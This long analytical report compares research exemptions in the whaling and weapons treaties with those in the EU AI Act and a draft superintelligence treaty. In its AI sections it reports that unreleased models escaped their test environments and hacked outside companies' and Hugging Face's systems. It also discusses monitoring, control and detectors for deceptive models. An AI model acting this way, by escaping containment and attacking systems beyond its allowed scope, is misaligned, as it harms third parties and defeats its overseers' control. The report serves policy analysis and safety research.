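Russia makes accusations of its own. In June 2026 Alexei Rtishchev, the general in charge of its chemical and biological defence troops, said that documents published by the US director of national intelligence proved that Ukraine had violated the convention. Feshchuk reported the claim for Russian state media in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. Ukraine has denied such charges since 2022.

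## What happens after a breach is found

Few accusations of misusing a research exemption lead to a ruling, but Australia's case against Japan did. After the International Court of Justice ruled against JARPA II in March 2014, Japan obeyed the order and designed a new programme. Japanese whalers were killing whales in the Antarctic again within two years, and Japan left the whaling convention in 2019.

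### What the court ordered

The judges told Japan to revoke its existing JARPA II permits and to grant no more "in pursuance of that programme". They did not forbid research whaling or require Japan to get anyone's approval for its next plan. They said in their reasoning, but not in the order, that they expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering new permits. The order did not cover Japan's research whaling in the North Pacific, which was still going on a year later, according to Mongabay.

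The court ruled after the whalers had finished for the season, so its order first affected whaling in 2014–15, according to East Asia Forum's *Why whaling will remain a thorny issue for Australia–Japan relations* (2014). A Japanese government spokesperson said the country would comply. Its ships still went south that season, but only for non-lethal research. In March 2015 they returned without a catch for the first time since research whaling began in 1987, the news agency AFP reported in *Japan must do more to justify whaling plans* (2015).

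### A request to wait

In September 2014 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) told its Scientific Committee to apply the court's test to research programmes. In *Resolution 2014-5* (2014), the IWC also asked the Committee whether data from killed whales were likely to improve the conservation and management of whales. This went beyond the court, whose judges had refused to consider whether a programme's aims were worth pursuing.

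The commission also asked governments to issue no more permits until the Committee had reviewed the programme and the commission had considered the Committee's report. By then the commission met only every two years. If the Committee reviewed a plan in 2015, the government would have to wait for the commission's 2016 meeting and miss at least one more Antarctic season.

Japan voted against the resolution, which was not binding. A campaigner quoted by Common Dreams (2014) nevertheless praised the commission for deciding to "close the loophole". Fifteen months later, Japan's whalers were hunting under new permits.

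### Japan's new plan

Japan submitted its plan in November 2014, less than eight months after the ruling. It called the programme NEWREP-A and proposed killing 333 Antarctic minke whales a year for 12 years, or 3,996 in all. JARPA II had targeted 850 minkes a year, as well as fin and humpback whales, which the new plan left out. The new programme aimed to collect better data for the commission's method of setting catch limits and to build models of the Antarctic ecosystem.

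The final version of the Government of Japan's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean* addresses the court's seven elements one by one.

| The court's criticism of JARPA II | Japan's answer in NEWREP-A |
|---|---|
| Little study of non-lethal methods | Trials of skin samples, satellite tags and a DNA method for finding a whale's age |
| A large catch, with little explanation of the sample sizes | A smaller catch, with a published calculation |
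| Targets left unchanged while catches fell | A backup plan for adjusting the research if bad weather or activists disrupted it |
| No end date | Twelve years, with targets for the first six and then a review |
| Few scientific papers | More papers in outside journals, and access to the data for other scientists |
| Little cooperation with related research | Joint work with Japanese institutes and the international body that manages Antarctic fishing |

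Most of these changes were improvements, though some required Japan to give up very little. The sample size of 333 also had a clearer basis than before. Officials based it on how many whales they would need to detect a change in the age at which minkes mature. They admitted that they had tried and failed to derive a number from the ecosystem research, so that half of the programme's stated purpose did not help justify the sample size.

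The officials also wrote that Japan wanted to resume commercial whaling and would use special permits to gather data for that purpose. Under the court's test, this motive did not count against the programme.

### What the reviewers said

A panel of experts met in Tokyo in February 2015 to review the proposal. It agreed that both aims were important and that the catches would not harm the stocks, and it welcomed the more quantitative approach to sample sizes. But it concluded that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling". It made 29 recommendations and wanted Japan to complete them before anyone reached a final conclusion on killing whales.

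The Government of Japan replied in its *Proponents' preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel* that only 13 of the recommendations affected the need for killing or the sample size, and gave five of them the highest priority. It also objected that the panel seemed to want Japan to rule out every conceivable non-lethal technique, including future ones. It thought it more reasonable to judge by the methods available now, and to kill whales in the meantime if those methods were not good enough.

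Japan's argument about future techniques was reasonable, since a reviewer can always imagine a better one. But most of the trials the panel wanted would have taken only a few years. The panel thought a gap of two or three years in the data would not seriously harm the research, and Japan had just gone a season without killing any whales. When a delay would do little harm, the applicant should run the trials first.

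Japan also set four conditions for replacing killing with a non-lethal method. The method had to provide the same kind of data, in sufficient quantity and quality, at a "realistic and reasonable" cost. The first three conditions are scientific, but the cost condition favours killing, because meat sales help pay for it. The court had criticised JARPA II partly because funding had influenced the programme's design.

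The full Scientific Committee reported in June 2015 that the proposal "contained insufficient information" for the panel to complete its review, according to AFP. A table in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Main items pointed out by the IWC's Scientific Committee* also lists the problem that the samples were "likely to be too small" to produce meaningful results. Japan had cut its target by about 60% after a court criticised it for killing too many whales, but a smaller sample doesn't make a study more reasonable if it can't answer the question.

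Japan promised to run more simulations to check the sample size and said it would start testing non-lethal methods in the first season, while also killing whales. The hunt began in December 2015, before the commission had considered the Committee's report.

At its next meeting, the IWC addressed timing again, stressing in *Resolution 2016-2* (2016) that it needed to make its recommendations early enough for a government to consider them before issuing a permit. By then, NEWREP-A's whalers had already finished their first season.

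### The catches

The figures up to 2008–09 come from the IWC's *Total catches* and include whales that crews shot but lost. Later figures come from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The table leaves out the few fin whales killed under JARPA II.

| Season | Antarctic minke whales killed | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 856 | JARPA II |
| 2006–07 | 508 | JARPA II |
| 2007–08 | 551 | JARPA II |
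| 2008–09 | 680 | JARPA II |
| 2009–10 | 506 | JARPA II |
| 2010–11 | 170 | JARPA II |
| 2011–12 | 266 | JARPA II |
| 2012–13 | 103 | JARPA II |
| 2013–14 | 251 | JARPA II |
| 2014–15 | 0 | None |
| 2015–16 | 333 | NEWREP-A |
| 2016–17 | 333 | NEWREP-A |
| 2017–18 | 333 | NEWREP-A |
| 2018–19 | 333 | NEWREP-A |

NEWREP-A's target was much lower than JARPA II's, but whalers killed 333 minkes a year under it, 69% more than the average of 198 in JARPA II's last four seasons. Compared with those seasons, the ruling reduced the catch for only one year. AFP attributes the low catches in the last two JARPA II seasons to the campaign group Sea Shepherd, whose activists disrupted the hunt at sea.

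The BBC's *Japanese whale hunters kill 122 pregnant minke* reports that 122 of the 333 minkes killed in 2017–18 were pregnant. Most mature female minkes are pregnant during the Antarctic season, so a random sample will include many pregnant whales, and the figure is not evidence that the research was a sham.

### Leaving the court

On 6 October 2015, about two months before the new hunt began, Japan stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over any dispute about "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea". Australia could therefore no longer ask the court whether NEWREP-A met the test the judges had set.

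Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* quotes Japan's official explanation that the procedures in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea were more suitable because they involve scientific and technical experts. This explanation has some merit, since the judges in the JARPA II case left several scientific questions undecided. But the timing suggests that Japan also wanted to avoid a second defeat.

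After the change, another government could still have taken Japan to the Law of the Sea tribunal or to arbitration, which is compulsory if the two sides can't agree on where to settle a dispute. But that government would have had to base its case on a convention that does not mention special permits, and no government tried.

Japan could leave the court's jurisdiction so easily because it had accepted that jurisdiction voluntarily, and the whaling convention has no clause that sends disputes to the court. If the convention had included one, a government could have left the court's jurisdiction only by leaving the convention as well.

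### The wildlife trade ruling and the withdrawal

In 2018 Japan also lost a dispute under CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species. Japan was found to have broken the convention's rules, according to Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019). The dispute was over meat from sei whales that Japan's research whalers had killed in the North Pacific, about 100 a year in the late 2000s.

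CITES restricts bringing the most endangered species ashore from the high seas for mainly commercial purposes. The whaling convention, by contrast, lets governments sell the meat from research whaling, so Japan could run a research programme that complied with the whaling convention and still break CITES by selling the meat it brought ashore. A research exemption could likewise restrict what people do with the product, since that is often easier to establish than the purpose of the research.

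Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention. After leaving, it could no longer issue permits under Article VIII, but the moratorium no longer applied to it. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019 and sent no more whaling fleets to the Antarctic.

### Did the ruling end Antarctic whaling?

The ruling ended one Antarctic whaling programme and made Japan scale down its plans for the next, but Japan itself ended the hunt when it left the convention about five years later. In the four seasons in between, whalers killed 1,332 minkes under permits that no court ever examined.

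The commission's vote in September 2018 against Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling is a more likely cause of Japan's withdrawal from the treaty than the court's ruling more than four years earlier. Resuming commercial whaling was Japan's long-standing aim, and it announced its withdrawal three months after the vote. By 2019 it had also adapted to the ruling by starting a new programme and shielding it from the court.

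The ruling probably still contributed to the decision to leave. It forced Japan to accept a smaller target and answer more questions about its research, and the CITES finding made the North Pacific programme less useful as a source of meat. Research whaling had become a poorer substitute for commercial whaling, so Japan had less to lose by giving it up.

The outcome was good for Antarctic minke whales, because NEWREP-A would have killed another 2,664 of them by early 2027 if it had run its full course. But the commission lost its authority over the whaling that Japan still does. A government that reports its permits and listens to criticism, even if it ignores much of it, is easier to influence than one that has left. Campaigners who mainly cared about the Antarctic could reasonably accept this, but people who wanted all whaling under international rules had less reason to be pleased.

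The countries that stayed in the commission are still arguing about the moratorium. At the meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, with support from Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo. Alberts reports that Grenada, which had not sponsored the text, withdrew it on the last day. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, as it had at several earlier meetings. The moratorium therefore remains in force, and so does the research exemption in Article VIII, which has not been amended since 1946.

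### Suspending Syria's vote

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike parties to the whaling convention, can suspend some of another party's rights if it ignores a request to correct a breach. They have used this power once, against Syria, and it took them years.

By November 2016 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had found Syrian forces responsible for three chemical attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council in 2017, so in June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention told the OPCW to identify the attackers itself. In April 2020 the OPCW's new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

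That July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the remaining questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights, according to the Oman Observer. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that this was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997.

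The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) barred Syria from voting, standing for election to the Executive Council or holding office in the organisation's main bodies. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its obligations, including the duty to admit inspectors. This was sensible, because a penalty that pushed Syria out of the treaty would have freed it from those obligations, as withdrawal freed Japan from the whaling moratorium.

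L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". Assad's government did not give up its hidden weapons to get its vote back. A government willing to gas its own citizens is unlikely to care much about voting rights. The suspension might have worried a government that valued its reputation more, but there has been no second case to test this.

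### How Syria got its vote back

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the OPCW's head reported that Syria had completed all the measures. This condition became awkward after Assad fell, because the new government was cooperating with inspectors but might never be able to give a complete account of the old programme.

In November 2025 the parties changed the rule to let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights in view of "any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to include weapons and sites that Assad's government had hidden, and on 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) that Syria had still not met the original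 condition, because most questions about its declaration were unresolved.

The parties were right to be flexible, because insisting on the original condition would have kept punishing a cooperative government for what its predecessor had hidden. But they had to improvise, and another suspended state may now hope for similar treatment, whatever the decision says about precedent. It would have been better to make the return of rights depend on things a government can control, such as opening its sites and records, and to make answering the remaining questions a separate duty.

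### When the next step is the Security Council

The OPCW also depends on others for stronger measures. In November 2023 its members asked its staff to help governments stop transfers of chemicals and equipment that could be used in weapons, and urged the UN General Assembly and Security Council to act on Syria (OPCW (2023)). Russia, Assad's ally, could veto any Security Council action.

A complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention reaches the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto, much sooner because no inspectorate investigates it first. Russia's 2022 complaint about laboratories in Ukraine ended at the Council without an investigation.

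The difference in voting rules matters as much as the lack of inspectors. Russia, China and Iran voted against suspending Syria's rights in the OPCW, and they lost because a two-thirds majority was enough. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention make decisions by consensus, so Syria could have blocked a similar decision there by itself.

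## Research exemptions in AI law and draft AI treaties

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against developers of general-purpose models. Within weeks, lawyers were arguing about the Act's research exemptions, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The Act is a domestic law that regulates AI without banning research on it, but its exemptions raise some of the same questions as those in the weapons treaties.

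### The two exclusions in the EU AI Act

The Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there. Article 2 contains two exclusions for research.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes AI that its makers built and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with its output. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow. A model that a university built just to study how neural networks store facts could qualify, but a company that built a model to study deception and also used it to write code for its products would probably lose the exemption. According to the recital reproduced by AI Act Explorer, other AI systems stay under the Act even when scientists use them for research, so a commercial chatbot is still covered when a laboratory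 experiments on it.

In ETO's copy of the Act, Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company releases a system or model, whatever the activity's purpose, so ordinary product development qualifies. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions." The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market.

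Neither exclusion mentions safety, so both apply equally to a company testing whether its model would deceive people and one testing whether customers would like it. Regulators therefore don't have to decide what counts as safety research, but the exclusions rest on the assumption that a model can do little harm before its release.

Companies also use models themselves before releasing them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines whether the Act covers such use, and calls this an open question. Pistillo notes that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, and suggests reading the clauses together:

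- While a company is still developing and testing a model, before using it internally, Article 2(8) excludes the work.
- Once the company starts using the model internally, the Act applies.
- If the company built the model solely for scientific research and development, and uses it only for that, Article 2(6) excludes it.

This reading would close a large gap but could leave a smaller, more worrying one. If research on AI counts as scientific research, a company could argue that a model built only to design better models is exempt.

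### Models that escaped from their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to MLex (2026). On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both developers briefed the Commission (Foo 2026). Anthropic later explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

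Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put into service an agent that escaped during development.

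An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, similarly told MLex that the Act should not leave "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

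The limit on real-world testing gives the Commission some support, because the models attacked real systems. The companies could answer that they had planned tests in a closed environment, and that an accident is not a test in real-world conditions. The Commission could reply that "real-world conditions" refers to where the model acted, whatever its developer believed. Article 2(8) does not settle which reading is correct.

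The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market. That reading is harder to defend, because the Act defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the EU market, and neither company was offering these models to anyone through the tests. If internal testing counted as placing on the market, Article 2(8) would exclude very little testing.

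Scannell's reading fits the wording better, but it would let a company run a dangerous, unreleased model in a badly secured test without breaking the Act. The Commission official's reading would let regulators act after a model escaped, but not check the test's security beforehand.

A different argument avoids some of these problems. Pistillo points out that developers of the most capable models covered by the Act must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be easiest to argue for a model the company later released in the EU, because the Act would then clearly cover it and the duty would extend back to its development.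 For a model that never reached the market, the company could still rely on the exemption.

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. It asked about security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies.

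On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. According to Stanciuc, the Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption. Lagodinsky told MLex that the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the EU should update the Act if the exemption really covers escaped models. Lagodinsky is right about the uncertainty, because a developer planning a security test now can't tell which rules would apply if the model escaped.

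### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules. The draft agreement would ban anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and fear that such AI could cause human extinction. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

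The United States and China would lead the agreement and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day, but either country could veto its decisions.

Article IV limits training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

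| Training run | Rule in the paper |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A small safety group could therefore train a modest model every week without asking anyone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the upper threshold, so nobody could train a new model that large without an exception.

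The draft does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together, so a developer might keep training one model in separate runs, each just below 10²² FLOP. With 16 chips, reaching the upper threshold would take about 100 weekly runs, so this would be a slow way to cheat. A larger monitored cluster would be faster, but inspectors would be more likely to notice.

### Where safety research fits in

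Article IV lets the technical body make exceptions for "safety evaluations", along with self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exception could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a smaller one. The draft does not define a safety evaluation. Researchers can usually test an existing model without training it, so this exception would matter most to those who want to train a model for a test. For example, they might train a model to deceive people and then check whether their methods can detect the deception.

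Article VIII restricts research as well as training, because better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computation. The restrictions cover work on better AI chips and three kinds of training methods: those that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", those that would dramatically reduce the computing power needed, and those that would help developers avoid monitoring. The draft leaves a division of the technical body to classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and prevent banned research.

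The article explicitly permits research on medical diagnosis and other specific applications, as long as the research does not advance general capabilities. It does not exempt safety research by name, but much of that research would be legal anyway, because studying how an existing model works does not necessarily make new models more capable.

The hard cases are methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Suppose a researcher invents a training method that makes models lie less and perform better at long tasks. If the gain in capability is small, the researcher could try the method on models below 10²² FLOP without permission. Before the researcher could use it on a larger model, the technical body would have to add it to a list of approved techniques, and either the United States or China could veto the addition. Inspectors from both countries would then have to approve the training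 run. The draft doesn't require them to give reasons for refusing.

If the division decided the gain was significant, the research itself would be restricted, whatever its purpose. In an urgent case, the technical body's director could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval.

The draft treaty gives safety researchers no right to continue their work, which is odd because it depends on that work to end its restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the ban once the field has a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control.

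Article IX lists ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. They include interviews with researchers, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and auditors embedded in "selected high-risk organizations". The United States and China would supply the auditors. These organisations could include former AI research companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Many safety groups would fit that description, so they could have auditors too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow what many of them are doing.

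Unlike the biological and chemical weapons treaties, the draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and require parties to offer them asylum or similar protection.

### The version on the book's website

The paper opens with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The book's website has another version of the paper's treaty, with the same computing thresholds but some different rules. Article IV of the website's version requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for exceptions, including those for safety evaluations, while the paper's version requires no such vote. The website's version also replaces the paper's technical body with an international agency called the ISIA.

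| | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors | The agency reviews the run; 30 days without a response counts as approval, but it can extend the deadline |
| Exceptions for safety evaluations | The technical body decides, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The agency decides after a two-thirds vote |
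| Improvements to training methods | Restricted if the gain is large enough | Restricted if they improve capabilities or efficiency at all |
| Approaches to AI other than machine learning | Restricted only if they would materially advance superintelligence or weaken verification | Restricted |
| Information about declared training runs | Shared with the United States and China | Kept confidential unless the agency finds a violation |
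| Embedded auditors | Supplied by the United States and China | Supplied by the agency |

A two-thirds vote on a two-member council would need both members, but on a larger council neither of them could block an exception alone. Under the paper's rules, a researcher who hears nothing from the inspectors can't start, while under the website's rules the researcher can start after 30 days unless the agency asks for more time.

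But the version on the If Anyone Builds It website would restrict more safety research. The restrictions in *Article VIII* cover any improvement to the methods for creating advanced models that makes them more capable or efficient, while the paper's version covers only significant gains. The website's rule would probably have restricted reinforcement learning from human feedback, despite its roots in safety research. *Article IX* would also let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts, while the paper mentions only their employment.

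### The treaties that the draft copies

Scher and colleagues borrow many of their rules from arms control:

| Part of the draft | Earlier treaty |
|---|---|
| Preamble and basic commitment | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Numerical limits on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 |
| Declaring and inspecting sites | START I, a US–Soviet nuclear treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention |
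| Watching chip factories | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors monitor former missile plants |
| Inspections of suspected sites, and disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Regular review conferences | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Biological Weapons Convention |

They acknowledge that these examples show only that governments can agree to such rules, not that the rules would work for AI. They take little from the weapons treaties' rules on permitted research, such as the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals.

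The precedents cited for the research restrictions themselves include no treaties and are mostly American secrecy and export laws. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for instance, made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But it did not stop American scientists from working on those weapons, so it is a weak precedent for banning research altogether. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a closer one, because biologists there agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments, though their guidelines were voluntary.

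### Using AI to improve AI

The paper's draft has no separate clause against using AI to improve AI. It would still ban such work if the research fell into a banned category, since the prohibition applies whether a person or a model does the research. This would be difficult to enforce, because inspectors can more easily find out whether someone is training a new model than whether someone is using an existing one for forbidden research.

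In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since, so by their reasoning a treaty signed now might need more intrusive monitoring of how people use models, as well as limits on training.

Some AI companies hope that models will do much of the safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reject this as a gamble. They argue that early models might not be able to solve the hardest safety problems, and that building more capable ones to solve them would increase the danger. Researchers would also need to trust the models, or be able to get useful work out of models they didn't trust. In line with this view, the draft would let people use existing models for safety research, but they could not build a more powerful one just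 because they hoped it would help.

Existing rules are much milder. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Both treat the activity as a danger for companies to manage. They don't ban it, so they have no exemption for safety research.

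### Assessors inside AI companies

Two companies have let outside assessors work with them more closely. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Pistillo, whose reading of the AI Act would bring more internal use under the law, works for Apollo Research.

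| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Four organisations, each with an agreed scope |
| Can the company remove material from reports? | Yes, through narrow redactions | Yes, if it is confidential |
| Control over publication | No veto over METR's reports | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

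Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits the staff's access better than their authority, since bank examiners work for regulators that can punish a bank. Scher and colleagues give another example of resident inspectors who work for a government agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

Companies have good reasons to redact some material, such as security details that would help someone steal a model. But a reader can't easily tell whether a missing passage contained a security detail or an embarrassing result. Delays also matter, because a warning about a model is less useful once the company has replaced that model. No treaty requires either company to admit assessors or gives an international body the right to read the assessors' findings.

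## Drafting an exemption for AI safety research

Suppose a treaty bans letting AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, but exempts safety research. A company applies to use the exemption. It has built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags deception, but the detector misses about 10% of the deceptive models it examines. The company wants AI agents to train small models to deceive, adjust the detector and test whether it then misses fewer. Its staff would set the goal and read the results, while the agents would design the experiments, write the code and run it.

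The request is invented, but researchers already work in a similar way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and used the scores to decide what to try next. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, which had about 150 attempts at each problem, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a treaty that banned such work would remove a cheap source of safety research.

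### Wording the purpose

The easiest clause to write would exempt "safety research" without defining it. Companies would then judge their own purposes, as governments do under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. A list of approved methods would be clearer, but it would soon miss new methods, as the chemical schedules missed Novichoks.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes most AI research, which shows what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who is trying. A drafter could use this distinction as a test for the exemption. The detector request would pass, because the company wants to know how often a deceptive model can escape notice. But the test would exclude experiments on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which are also safety research, because they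 measure what a system can do.

It would be better to exempt research on a specific question, such as how often a given detector misses deception in models trained to deceive. A reviewer could then check whether each training run helps to answer it. The question should also cover false alarms, since a detector that flags every model never misses one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

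In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues avoid some arguments about purpose by stating that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This is harsh on honest mistakes, but it would stop a company from excusing an oversized run with a safety purpose it came up with after inspectors had found the run.

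A reviewer should worry if exempt results start to appear in the company's products. Chen and colleagues took this step openly when they had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The result came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. Safety research is of little use if nobody may apply it, so a treaty should not ban the use of exempt results in products, but it could require a separate permit.

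### Telling safety research from capability research

Even research with a narrow purpose may make models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks meant to measure safety were measuring general ability instead. They ranked 26 chat models by a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests, then compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, 100% would mean the same order and −100% the reverse.

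| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

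A company could have raised its scores on the first three benchmarks just by training a bigger model, and then advertised the higher scores as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on the last two. Ren and colleagues found that intuition did not reliably predict which benchmarks would track capability, and recommended measuring the correlation for each one.

Later work with more benchmarks found a more complicated pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour each correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. They measured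 something different from tests of whether models wrongly refuse harmless ones, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

Correlations between benchmarks can also depend on which score is used and how many models are tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a test of general knowledge and R-Judge's headline score, but only 0.16 between the same test and the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless. They also found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when they tested 18 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave.

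A higher score on a benchmark labeled "safety" therefore doesn't establish that a company's work is safety research. But these studies compare different models, and a reviewer needs to know what one method does to one model. That is easier to test, by training the model with and without the method and comparing its abilities.

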